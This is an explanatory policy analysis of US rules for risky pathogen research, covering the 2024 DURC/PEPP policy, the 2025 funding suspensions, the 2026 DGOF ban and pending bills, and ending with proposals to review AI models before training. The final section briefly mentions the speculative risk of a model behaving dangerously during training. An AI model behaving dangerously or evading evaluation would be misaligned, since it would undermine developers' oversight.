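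Almost any experiment on a virus could conceivably go wrong. Under the guidance, the test excludes outcomes that are very unlikely given existing evidence, so that reviewers can concentrate on the experiments with the greatest risks. If an excluded outcome occurs anyway, the scientist must stop work and report it.

The definition still leaves a wide gap between "highly unlikely" and 50%. A 10% chance would probably count as non-trivial, but experts could reasonably disagree about 1%. The Australian scientists who made the lethal mousepox virus had thought such a result possible but unlikely, and a forecast like theirs could either meet the definition or fall short of it.

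*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a workshop participant's suggestion for narrowing this gap. The policy would replace words such as "potentially" and "highly likely" with defined levels of confidence, like those intelligence analysts use. This would make disagreements easier to see, but a reviewer would still need evidence for choosing one level over another.

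Reviewers must also estimate the chance that an experiment will produce a virus and then judge how that virus would probably behave in people, because the definition of a PPP uses the word "likely" for both the pathogen's spread and its severity. The definition of "reasonably anticipated" helps with the first judgment but not the second.

### Why a small chance can justify a review

A simple calculation shows why it makes sense to review an experiment that will probably turn out to be harmless. All the figures below are illustrative, and the calculation covers only accidents:

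*expected deaths = chance of the dangerous result × chance that it then causes an outbreak × deaths in the outbreak*

| Hypothetical experiment | Chance of dangerous result | Chance of an outbreak if it occurs | Deaths in an outbreak | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza experiment that will probably weaken the virus | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 50 |
| Experiment that will probably make a poorly spreading bacterium more harmful | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 |
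| Influenza experiment with a very unlikely dangerous result | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 1 |

A rule that required a probability above 50% would send the bacterium for review but neither influenza experiment. The first influenza experiment is much less likely to produce its dangerous result than the bacterium experiment, but its expected toll is more than 5,000 times as high. A review that led the laboratory to halve the risk would prevent 25 expected deaths.

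The last row shows a drawback of excluding very unlikely outcomes. With these figures, the second influenza experiment is still over 100 times as dangerous as the bacterium, but experts might call its dangerous result "highly unlikely" and let the experiment go ahead without review. The practical argument for excluding such outcomes is that scientists can rarely tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million, and a rule that covered both might send nearly every virus experiment to a federal panel.

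The expected toll also depends on how bad the outcome would be, but the policy's definition of "reasonably anticipated" covers only likelihood. The same definition applies to a crop disease and to a possible pandemic. A sensible reviewer would count a lower probability as "non-trivial" when the possible harm is greater, and the guidance's influenza example suggests this approach, but the definition does not require it.

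### From proposal to approved experiment

Suppose a university scientist wants NIH money for the MERS study. The scientist first checks whether the research meets the first two conditions of either category. They don't have to decide whether it is DURC or will produce a PEPP, because the university's committee, the IRE, decides that. The scientist submits the proposal to NIH with a note that it may need review.

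NIH then puts the proposal through ordinary scientific review. The committee doesn't have to assess the project unless NIH is considering funding it. The committee checks the scientist's assessment and makes the final judgment for each category, though NIH can disagree. The university must report the decision to NIH within 30 days of the committee's review, even if the committee finds that the project is in neither category.

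If the committee puts the research in either category, it works with the scientist to assess the risks and benefits and draft a risk mitigation plan. The university must send NIH the plan within 90 days of the committee's decision. The US government guidance says most of the assessment will be a matter of judgment, and allows phrases such as "less likely" in place of numbers.

The plan must identify the risks and explain how the university will reduce them. Possible measures include changing the experiment, adding containment or security, and reporting results more often. The scientist might also check before starting whether existing drugs would work against the new organism. For the MERS study, the guidance suggests considering a weakened virus or a computer model instead. If no set of measures is adequate, the agency should consider refusing to fund the study or asking the scientist to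 leave details out of any publication.

The next stage depends on the category.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal review | Panel at the funding agency | Panel at the department above the agency |
| Minimum rank of the deciding official | Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career officials | Assistant Secretary, or a designee no lower than Deputy Assistant Secretary |
| Progress reports | Every year | Every six months |

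In both categories, an official legally responsible for awarding the funds can make the decision instead, even if they don't hold the rank in the table. This could leave the decision with someone at the agency that wants to fund the work. The usual rule for Category 2 is the one the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes, which requires approval from a senior political official.

The MERS study would go to the HHS panel, whose members must have expertise in fields including biosafety, medical treatments, law enforcement, ethics and public health. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies also have a chance to share relevant information. They may know about a threat that a university committee could not discover.

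The panel applies seven of the eight P3CO criteria. Among other things, the potential benefits must justify the potential risks, and there must be no safer method that is equally effective. The policy dropped the remaining criterion, which required the pathogen to be a credible source of a future human pandemic. Epstein considered the 2013 version of that requirement the most important criterion. A panel can still consider the pathogen's pandemic potential when weighing the benefits, but it no longer has to reject a proposal that fails the requirement.

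If a proposal fails any of the seven criteria, the panel must recommend against funding it. Otherwise the panel can recommend funding the work as proposed, or only with changes to the experiments or extra safeguards. The funding agency makes the final decision, but it must give the panel at least 72 hours' notice before funding the project. The department must also keep a record of any substantial departure from the panel's advice. These requirements make it harder for an agency to ignore the panel quietly.

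The federal review should take no more than 90 days "to the extent practicable". If the university also used its full 90 days, the plan would be approved about six months after the committee's decision, in addition to the time for scientific review. NIH's Amy Patterson had expected the 2013 procedure for H5N1 to add only three or four weeks. However, the delay applies only to experiments that fall into one of the policy's categories.

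Several other requirements address problems from the P3CO years. Departments should publish the types of expertise on their panels, and the government should publish a yearly summary of the Category 2 experiments it has funded. An institution that passes federal money to a partner must make sure the partner follows the same rules. The government also said it would not fund research in either category in seven countries, including China, except in exceptional circumstances.

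### When a result comes as a surprise

Scientists must keep assessing their research after it starts. If it later appears that a project may fall within either category, the PI must halt work, notify the agency and the institution, and ask the committee to assess it. Work can resume only after the agency approves the assessment and a plan. The duty to halt makes it more reasonable to excuse very unlikely outcomes from advance review, because a scientist who turns out to be wrong is supposed to stop.

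The scientist has to recognize the result first, which may be difficult because an experiment in cells or animals can suggest that a virus has become more dangerous to people without proving it. The US government guidance partly addresses this for Category 2 projects by letting the department panel decide in advance what will count as an unexpected result, such as an increase in a virus's ability to cause disease above a certain level. If the virus passes that level, the agency must tell the panel, which then decides whether to review the project again.

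NIH had set a similar limit for EcoHealth's hybrid viruses, but had never clearly explained how or how quickly EcoHealth should report a result that exceeded it. The 2024 documents only partly fix this. Under the guidance, the scientist should report an unexpected result "immediately", but there is no deadline in hours or days. A panel could add one to the risk mitigation plan, but a scientist whose project had never needed a plan would have only the general instruction.

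### Emergencies and computer models

A department's head can waive these reviews for research urgently needed to respond to an actual or potential emergency involving a biological incident. The waiver must be necessary for an effective response, and the head must decide that its benefits exceed its risks. It lasts 180 days and can be renewed without limit. Other rules, including the select agent regulations, still apply.

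The waiver covers all research proposals on a particular agent, which would help during an outbreak, when many laboratories need to start work quickly. But it also covers proposals to make the agent more dangerous. Early in a pandemic, when few people are immune and there may be no vaccine, an accident with an enhanced version could be especially harmful. A department could have limited this risk by suspending only the Category 1 reviews, which the policy allows.

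The 2024 US Government policy doesn't require any review of research done entirely on computers, but it encourages institutions to assess computer models, including AI models, that could directly help someone design a PEPP or a new biological agent. The institution would weigh the benefits against the risks, then decide whether to go ahead and whether to publish the model in full, in part, or not at all.

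### Praise and criticism

Many researchers were relieved that the policy was narrower than they had feared. According to The Dispatch's *New U.S. Rules for Dangerous Pathogen Research, Explained*, some had worried that the NSABB's 2023 proposals would affect work on the common cold. Nicole Lurie, a former head of emergency preparedness at HHS, said of the officials who wrote the policy, "I think they got it better". Larry Schlesinger, head of the Texas Biomedical Research Institute, thought the rules were clearer than before and would not impede research there. The institute already exceeded the existing standards, so it probably had less to change than most.

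The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called the policy a "strong step" toward preventing serious accidents and misuse. It wanted Congress to extend the rules to privately funded work and make sure agencies had enough resources to enforce them. It also wanted agencies to report on their decisions every three months so researchers could learn from them.

The people who would have to apply the policy were much less satisfied. Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers for two days in October 2024, seven months before the policy was due to take effect. Most participants supported its aims but thought it was vague, hard to read and expensive to implement. The organizers invited people through professional networks, so the group was not a random sample, and participants were predicting problems they had not yet experienced.

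Some of the complaints were mistaken about what the policy says. One participant asked how the government was defining "reasonably", although the policy defines "reasonably anticipated". Another objected that it covered only human diseases, but Category 1 includes animal and plant pathogens. A third feared having to review routine *E. coli* work whenever it changed which hosts the bacteria could infect, but Category 1 covers only listed agents. These mistakes still support the broader complaint about clarity, because if biosafety professionals misunderstand a 30-page policy with more than 80 pages of guidance, many scientists probably will too.

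Participants had a stronger case when they complained about missing guidance. They didn't know what federal inspections would involve, who would carry them out, or how agencies would treat projects that already had funding. Some institutions had delayed preparing while they waited for the agencies to explain. Participants also objected that the government had given institutions more work without more money. Large universities may be able to absorb the cost, but a small institution might have to hire staff or stop doing research that could need review.

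The policy relies on scientists to identify their own risky work. Schlesinger told The Dispatch that this was an appropriate way to manage risk rather than a loophole, but one workshop participant predicted that scientists would become "wordsmiths" who described their projects in ways that avoided review. Lurie also expected some people to find ways around the policy, as they would with any policy.

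The procedure gives the critics some reason for concern. A university committee that decides a project is outside both categories must tell the agency, which can check the decision, but the guidance doesn't require a PI who reaches the same conclusion to tell anyone. The agency can still ask questions about a proposal, but it may have little reason to suspect a problem. An honest scientist who underestimates a risk can therefore end the process at the first step. A stronger rule would require PIs who work with certain pathogens to submit a short explanation even when they think no review is necessary, though this would add to the paperwork that practitioners already resented.

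One participant objected to predicting which experiments could produce a pandemic pathogen, arguing that scientists often can't say with reasonable certainty what result an experiment will have until they have run and repeated it. That is true, but the policy requires reviewers only to decide whether the chance is large enough to justify a closer look. The objection is stronger near the lower end of the range, where one expert may estimate 1% and another 0.1%, with little evidence to show who is right.

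Critics and supporters largely agreed that the policy's reach was too limited. An institution with federal funding might have to apply the same procedures to work it paid for in other ways, but its own committee would manage that review. A project like Boston University's hybrid could therefore still go ahead without a federal official assessing it. Institutions without federal life-science funding had no obligations under the policy. Some workshop participants wanted a law with fines for violations, and others worried that risky research would move to places with weaker rules. In May 2025, the month the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it and to develop a strategy for research that isn't federally funded.

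## From case-by-case approval to prohibition, 2025 and 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. In it, he accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with "insufficient levels of oversight". He directed agencies to suspend funding for such research and gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

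The order covered research that makes a disease-causing organism or toxin more harmful or transmissible. It also had to be research that could have "significant societal consequences" and that would "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes. These outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 dual-use policy. But officials had used the 2012 list to decide which projects needed a closer look, and only for 15 agents. Trump's order had no list of agents, and a project that met the definition lost its federal funding, at least for a time.

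The words "seek or achieve" fit poorly with experiments whose results are uncertain. A scientist seeks a more transmissible virus if the work aims to make one, and achieves it once the virus exists. An experiment that has another aim but a fair chance of making such a virus by accident arguably does neither until the virus appears. Read literally, the order might not have covered EcoHealth's hybrid coronaviruses in advance, since NIH described the troubling result in mice as unintended.

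In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed some of the order's measures against misuse but warned that the order threatened research essential to pandemic preparedness.

### Which rules applied in the meantime

Two days after the order, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) withdrew the agency's January instructions for applying the 2024 policy. NIH also stopped accepting applications for research that met the order's definition. In *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, a report for the magazine *Reason*, Britschgi (2025) dates the suspension of the 2024 policy to January, but NIH's May notice describes the policy as still set to take effect on 6 May. Either way, the policy was in force at NIH for a day at most.

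The rules for risky research outside the order's definition were less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted that it was uncertain whether the old distinction between DURC and gain-of-function research would survive. The 2012 and 2014 dual-use policies and the P3CO guidance may have kept some force, since the 2026 policy lists all three among those it replaces. The select agent regulations, which are law, continued to apply.

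On 18 June NIH went further in a second notice, also called NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025). It said it would terminate dangerous gain-of-function projects run by foreign organizations in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight. It would suspend all other such projects, including collaborations it supported but did not fund, at least until the new policy was in place. Officials had exempted many projects from the 2014 pause, but this time NIH refused to consider requests for exceptions. It also gave everyone with an NIH award until 30 June to search their own research for projects NIH had missed.

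### The search for projects to suspend

NIH also searched its own grants. It described the search in a statement reposted by the cancer news site OncoDaily as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The director's office asked NIAID, the infectious disease institute, for projects that might fall under the definition. NIAID staff drew up a list, then removed the projects they decided did not meet the definition. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, considered this inappropriate and ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

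According to Britschgi, NIH announced in July that it was suspending funding for 40 projects. Many concerned tuberculosis. *TAG statement on suspension of TB funding over White House gain-of-function fictions* (2025), from the HIV and tuberculosis research advocacy organization Treatment Action Group, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards by 24 July. If both counts refer to the same list, tuberculosis made up more than half of it. The 2024 policy's list of agents had not included the tuberculosis bacterium.

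Treatment Action Group argued that these studies had nothing to do with making tuberculosis more dangerous. Some were meant to weaken the bacterium, and others to find ways around its existing drug resistance. The group also cited a *Washington Post* report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers considered safe.

Critics of gain-of-function research disliked the list too, mainly because it contained almost no work on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has opposed this research for years, told Britschgi that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition and belonged on the list. He accused the NIH officials in charge of virology grants of deliberately failing to report them. Outsiders can't easily check the officials' motives, but it is hard to see why a search for research that could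 start a pandemic would mostly find work on bacteria and fungi.

The way NIH selected projects probably explains some of the false alarms. Its leaders asked for every project that *might* meet the definition and then suspended the whole list. A broad search is sensible if a review follows, because harmless projects are delayed by only a few weeks. In this case they lost their funding, and the scientists had no way to ask for an exception.

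### The missed deadline

OSTP missed its 2 September 2025 deadline for publishing the new policy. It had also missed a deadline in early August for a policy on synthetic DNA. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay.

NIH had dismissed Nickels in August. Another adviser, Edward Hammond, also lost his position that month. He said the White House had requested his removal, though he had already planned to resign over the direction of the policy. Nickels said the arguments inside NIH were about how much the public would see and whether parts of the government could bypass the process on national security grounds.

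Supporters of tighter rules began to fear that the final policy would be weak. Ebright thought it might restrict only research in China and other countries of concern, which he called "a tragic error" because the same experiment is just as dangerous in the United States. After the *Daily Caller* reported that NIH planned to keep funding the creation of new pandemic viruses, NIH called the story inaccurate and pointed out that OSTP was leading work on the policy.

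OSTP approved the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and the administration made it public on 28 July. The final version was much broader than Ebright had feared.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The US Government policy bars federal funding for DGOF research at home and abroad. Research falls into this category if it could have "significant negative societal consequences" and it seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes:

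1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response or making a vaccine less effective
3. making an agent resist useful drugs or other treatments, or evade detection
4. making an agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues an agent can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to an agent
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

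The first item includes making mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Some biologists fear that immune systems would fail to recognize them.

The government describes the 2026 policy as a shift from a "list-based approach" to a risk-based one. This description fits the dual-use rules, which had always depended on a list of agents, but the P3CO framework and Category 2 of the 2024 policy could already cover any pathogen. For pandemic research, the greater change is that a single outcome is now enough for an experiment to be covered. The P3CO framework required both high transmissibility and high virulence, so it might not have covered the proposed mpox experiment. Under the 2026 policy, making mpox more virulent is sufficient if the result could do serious harm to society.

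The policy also defines an agent very broadly, covering any microorganism, infectious material or toxin that can harm a living thing, and even microbes that spoil food or damage equipment. The main limit is therefore the requirement about societal consequences. Examples in the policy include a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system, and trade losses that hurt agriculture. Harmful information counts as well. But research meets the requirement if it "could" have such consequences, and the policy doesn't specify how likely they must be.

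Agencies also may not fund life-science research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by institutions or individuals of concern, even if the experiment is harmless. Before funding research in other foreign countries, an agency must assess the threat and whether the institution can provide adequate oversight.

### Substantial risk and mere potential

The category below prohibited research is "potential DGOF research", which "could potentially result" in one of the same seven outcomes and could also have significant negative consequences. Agencies may fund this research after the ITPRB, the new federal panel, reviews it.

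The boundary between the two categories depends on the difference between "substantial risk" and "could potentially", but the policy defines neither phrase. It does define "has the potential", in almost the same words that the 2024 policy used to define "reasonably anticipated", including "non-trivial likelihood".

The policy doesn't spell it out, but the most natural reading is that the same definition applies to potential DGOF research. An experiment would then need no federal review if a dangerous result is highly unlikely, need ITPRB review if the chance is non-trivial, and be ineligible for federal money if the chance is substantial. If "could potentially" instead covers anything technically possible, the ITPRB would have to review a large part of microbiology.

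Even on the sensible reading, experts will disagree about where a substantial risk begins. Suppose they give an influenza experiment a 15% chance of making the virus more transmissible. One agency might send it to the ITPRB, while another might conclude that it can't fund it. The 2024 policy's vague wording left officials unsure whether a project needed a review, but a cautious official could ask for one. The 2026 policy adds a second, higher threshold that is also vague, and a cautious official who is unsure whether a project crosses it would refuse to fund the work.

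In some cases it is enough that the scientist seeks the outcome, and nobody needs to estimate its probability. The H5N1 ferret experiments therefore seem unlikely to get federal funding now, although an NIH official had thought they would probably pass the 2013 review.

### What the ITPRB decides

Reviewers under the 2024 policy asked whether an experiment's potential benefits justified its risks, so an agency could still pay a laboratory to create a PEPP. The ITPRB mainly checks that a project is not DGOF research, so its approval is more a finding that the experiment falls outside the ban than a judgment that the danger is worth accepting.

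The table compares the strictest review under the 2024 policy with the new one.

| | 2024 policy, Category 2 | 2026 policy, potential DGOF |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Do the benefits justify the risks? | Does the project stay outside the ban? |
| Reviewer | A panel in each department | One panel for the whole government |
| What the public learns about members | Types of expertise | Names |
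| Purpose of the risk mitigation plan | Make dangerous work acceptably safe | Change the work so that it isn't DGOF |
| Time for federal review | 90 days, if practicable | 90 days, if practicable |
| Urgent research | Department head can waive review | Faster review, within 30 days |

The risk mitigation plan has changed along with the question. It must include changes to the experiment that ensure "no DGOF research will be conducted", and the policy states that a plan is not a way to allow DGOF or potential DGOF research. Taken literally, this conflicts with the rule that agencies can fund potential DGOF research after review. Perhaps the changes are meant to remove even the potential for a dangerous result. If the experiment's result is unknown, that may be impossible without dropping the part the scientist wanted to learn from.

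The policy still includes some weighing of benefits. Scientists and their institution's committee, the IRE, must give the ITPRB a full risk-benefit assessment. A footnote to the definition of DGOF research also says that some research will help develop medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and that this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm to society.

How officials use the footnote could determine whether an agency can fund some research. Before the 2014 pause, for example, some scientists were adapting the MERS virus to mice to test treatments. Such work seeks to change which hosts the virus can infect, which is one of the listed outcomes. If officials count the value of the treatments when deciding whether the research is DGOF, an agency could still fund it; otherwise, it would have to refuse.

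The generous reading, under which a project's benefit can take it out of the banned class, would bring back much of the case-by-case judgment that the ban was supposed to replace. The principal investigator would make that judgment first, because they have to classify the project before anyone else sees it. This reading is also hard to reconcile with another part of the policy, which rules out this class of research "in any circumstance".

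The ITPRB improves on the old HHS panel in a few respects. HHS kept its panel's membership secret, whereas the government must publish the names of the ITPRB's members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The ITPRB must also report its recommendations publicly every year. Its members' expertise must range from microbiology and biosafety to cybersecurity and ethics, and intelligence and law enforcement agencies can contribute information. Officials will need to protect members from the kind of threats that HHS staff received.

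The panel's independence is more doubtful. The federal funding agencies must set it up, and its members will include government officials. The panel makes a "final recommendation" to the agency that wants to fund the work, but it isn't clear from the policy whether the agency must follow it. Britschgi points out that oversight independent of the departments that fund the research would require an act of Congress.

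### Attestations, audits and surprise results

Under the 2024 policy, a PI who decided that an experiment needed no review didn't have to tell anyone. The 2026 policy requires every PI in the life sciences to attest in writing, before applying for federal money, whether the research is DGOF or potential DGOF. The institution must confirm that the attestation is correct, and an official it designates for this purpose certifies the application under penalty of law. The agency then checks the attestations for the proposals it is considering funding.

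The ITPRB may also randomly audit "up to 25%" of negative attestations each year, those in which a PI reported no DGOF concern. This gives scientists a reason to think carefully before signing. But the panel could audit far fewer, and even at the full rate it would miss about three out of four wrong attestations. Since every life-science proposal needs an attestation, auditing a quarter of the negative ones could also leave the panel little time for the projects that PIs did flag. It would probably catch more mistakes by concentrating on work with dangerous viruses, although the policy describes the audits as random.

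The ban also gives researchers a stronger reason to play down a project's risks. Reporting a possible PEPP under the 2024 policy meant several months of delay, but a PI who reports a substantial risk now loses any chance of federal funding for the experiment. The policy relies on penalties to deter this, including up to five years without federal life-science funds, and it treats a deliberately false attestation as a violation.

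Those penalties can also apply when a scientist fails to "recognize and report" an unanticipated result. The 24-hour reporting rule applies as soon as research *may* meet the definition of DGOF, so a laboratory can't wait until it is certain. This is a clear improvement on the vague reporting condition in the EcoHealth grant. If a result only makes the project potential DGOF, the PI should halt and inform the agency, but there is no deadline.

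A scientist still has to notice the result. Under the 2024 guidance, a panel could set measurable warning signs in advance. The 2026 policy has no equivalent, although agencies could add such signs in their own guidance or in grant terms. It also drops the 2024 requirement to account for dangerous organisms and destroy them when they are no longer needed.

The main federal check on research that an institution pays for without federal money is an annual report. A university that repeated the Boston University experiment with its own money would have to identify the project and tell its main federal funder within the year, but the experiment could be over by then.

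### Faster review, and research on computers

An agency head can ask for an expedited review if the benefits of the research exceed its risks and the work either responds to a declared public health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. The agency head must first consult the director of OSTP and the president's national security adviser. The ITPRB then has 30 days, or less if the matter is urgent.

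This is stricter than the waiver in the 2024 policy, which let a department skip the reviews for 180 days at a time. It also seems to settle the dispute that Nickels described, because agencies can get a faster review on national security grounds but cannot skip it. The text does not allow the ITPRB to approve DGOF research in an emergency, although officials might try to use the footnote on medical benefits to do so.

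The ban doesn't apply to research done purely on computers unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Scientists can use federal money to build software that models pathogens, and even to design new ones, but the policy applies when a proposal includes plans to make the organism. This limit is reasonable for accidents, since a computer file can't infect anyone, but less so for misuse. The policy lists dangerous information as a possible harm to society, and the design of a new pathogen is dangerous information.

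OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, replacing the 2024 policy's advice that institutions assess risky computer models themselves. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the group as an oversight body that will review how scientists use AI, but the policy gives it no power to stop or approve anything. Nextgov also reports that in June 2026 technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, called for a law requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening would check orders when somebody tries to turn a design into an organism, regardless of who funds the work.

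### Unfinished implementation

The government set itself a tight schedule:

| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | Agencies establish the ITPRB |
| 17 November 2026 | Agencies issue guidance to research institutions, and officials draw up the list of foreign entities of concern |
| 16 January 2027 | Institutions set up their IREs, designate a contact and begin annual training, and agencies add the new terms to their awards |

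One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance, but another gives them 180, which would move the deadline to 16 January. NIH's 28 July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the 120-day period.

Scientists whose projects NIH suspended in 2025 depend on this schedule. NIH stated in the notice that their work would remain on hold until the guidance and the review process were ready. Even then, NIH will process the projects under the new policy before they can restart. The suspensions were still in force in August, according to Cobb's (2026) *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, an update for a federation of biology societies, and in early September, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page.

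NIH's guidance still appeared to be missing after the November deadline. In late November, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of new rules for researchers, placed the policy under future changes and advised institutions to keep watching for agency guidance. The list was otherwise up to date, and included an NIH notice from 16 November and NIH's new guidance on buying synthetic DNA. Harvard has good reason to follow NIH's guidance closely, though its list doesn't prove that NIH missed the deadline. The list doesn't mention the ITPRB, so it can't show whether agencies established the panel by 18 October.

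Guidance issued on 17 November would give institutions 60 days to form committees, write procedures and train researchers. Later guidance would leave them less time. Institutions cannot send an agency proposals for potential DGOF research until those procedures are in place. By then, some suspended projects will have been on hold for about a year and a half.

Institutions are also preparing for a separate biosafety policy, which NIH proposed in August 2026. It would extend NIH's rules from genetically engineered material to a wider range of biological hazards, with stricter review for riskier work. The public could comment until 19 October, and Harvard Medical School listed the draft as still under consideration. The policy would do more about ordinary laboratory accidents than the DGOF ban, which does not restrict most work with dangerous natural pathogens.

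### Support and opposition

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya, a longtime critic of gain-of-function research, said the policy fulfilled a promise from his confirmation hearing. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) called it a "paradigm shift" and the first explicit prohibition on this research. He mainly argued that some categories of research are too risky to pursue. When Trump signed the order in 2025, Bhattacharya had also denied that such research protects anyone from pandemics. If he is right, a ban gives up little, and reviewers no longer have to make estimates they can't make well.

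The US Government also presents the policy as a "single, clear standard" to replace several complex and subjective ones. The policy is simpler in some ways, since it has one panel and one list of outcomes, but it is still subjective because it depends on undefined terms such as "substantial risk".

Microbiologists objected mainly that the policy was too broad. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would make it harder for the country to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. HHS had already promised in its news release welcoming the policy that the United States would continue to support research on vaccines, treatments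 and diagnostics.

Practitioners were divided too. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who runs infection prevention at a California hospital, argued that ending the funding would weaken prevention. The consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. Vangie Dennis, also a consultant, viewed the policy more favorably, as an effort to reduce risk while continuing to support science.

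Doran's question about the gap has a fairly good answer, because the HHS panel never reviewed the experiments that caused the main disputes. Segal's proposal would reduce accidents, but better facilities can't prevent someone from misusing a published result. The critics' objection about breadth is stronger. NIH's 2025 suspensions relied on nearly the same seven outcomes and stopped many tuberculosis studies. The new requirement for an ITPRB review could prevent a repeat if the panel clears harmless projects quickly, but nobody can judge that until it has decided some cases.

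### Bills in Congress

A later administration could replace the 2026 policy as easily as this one replaced the policy before it. Several members of Congress want to put review or prohibition into law. The Congressional Research Service lists three bills from 2025, S. 738 and S. 854 in the Senate and H.R. 1864 in the House.

According to GAO, one of the Senate bills would ban federal research grants to institutions that conduct certain gain-of-function research on pathogens such as influenza viruses and coronaviruses. Because the ban would apply to the institution, a university might lose its grants even if it had paid for the experiment with its own money. That would be a much stronger deterrent than the annual report required by the 2026 policy, but it would not deter a company with no federal grants.

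The other two bills would create an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk life-science research. The House bill would name it the Life Sciences Research Security Board, require agencies to refer projects to it, and provide for GAO audits. The Senate version is the Risky Research Review Act, sponsored by Republican Rand Paul and Democrat Gary Peters. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reports that Paul has introduced such legislation several times and that it would cover every department that funds biomedical projects.

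The board would have more power than the ITPRB because funding would depend on its approval. Robert Redfield, who directed the CDC during Trump's first term, and his coauthor at the Heritage Foundation favor this approach in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* (Redfield and Moffit 2026). They want an independent commission, rather than NIH, to make the final decision on risky grants. That would remove the conflict of interest that arises when an agency judges research it wants to fund. But the board would still know only about the projects agencies referred to it, unless it or GAO found projects they hadn't referred in an audit.

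Neither version of the board bill would extend review to privately funded research. Trump's 2025 order directed agency heads to develop a strategy to "govern, limit and track" certain research done without federal money, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's summary, *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*. Under the 2026 policy, a working group will only explore the options, including legislation. For now, a company that takes no federal money can run an experiment that the government considers too dangerous to fund, provided it complies with the select agent regulations and other existing laws.

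## How review before training entered AI policy, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, researchers began proposing ways to judge AI models before or during training. They had few rules to build on, because US pathogen policy barely covered research done purely on computers (the 2026 policy still mostly exempts it) and AI law mainly concerned products already in use.

Toby Shevlane and colleagues made an early proposal for review before training, which they called "responsible training", in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). Before starting a large run, a developer would test weaker models, such as its previous models or small experimental versions of the new one, for early signs of dangerous abilities. It would repeat the tests during the run. If a result was worrying, the developer could pause to study the cause, change the data or the training method, or train a smaller model instead.

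### Language models as dual-use research

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) takes the seven kinds of dangerous result that the NSABB listed for biology in 2007 and rewrites each one for AI. For example, the counterpart to making a vaccine less effective is that language models have outpaced the tools for detecting machine-written text. The counterpart to changing the hosts a pathogen can infect is the low cost of copying a model, which lets more people misuse it.

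Some of these pairs fit loosely. A biologist can ask whether a particular experiment would let a virus infect a new host, but the AI version describes a trend across the whole field. The paper concluded that research on powerful generative AI should count as DURC. In biology the category is useful because it leaves most research out. Applying it to all large language models wouldn't help a reviewer decide which training runs are risky.

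The paper recommended that developers use good training data, test models for misuse and unintended harm, publish the results and mark machine-written text. It did not propose that anyone approve a model before training. It cited the P3CO framework as a way of sharing responsibility among the people involved, and said little about the framework's role in funding decisions. It also presented the DURC label as a useful political signal that language models affect the whole of society.

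Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledged that guidelines for biologists had used phrases such as "highly unlikely but still credible", which scientists could hardly apply in the laboratory, and that the usual funding conditions would not bind most AI developers. They also expected any framework to lack "teeth", because small groups in many countries could copy and adapt models cheaply.

### Licensing the research stage

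*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, looked for lessons in the select agent program, the licensing scheme for listed pathogens and toxins. It mentions the DURC and P3CO policies only briefly, to point out that they bind only institutions with federal funding. Because the study is about a licensing law, it is often a poor guide to how well officials can review an experiment before its result is known.

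The program interested them because it applies to research. Most licensing schemes apply only when a company wants to sell a product or use it widely, which is too late to prevent a laboratory accident or the theft of an unreleased AI model. They also mentioned a more speculative risk, that a model might start behaving dangerously while still in training.

They found some evidence that the program stops risky work. It suspended or revoked 10 registrations from 2003 through 2016, when about 300 entities were registered. Between 2014 and 2021, laboratories asked about 113 experiments that might fall under its special restrictions. Officials decided that 20 did and refused eight of them because the results could have made a human disease harder to control.

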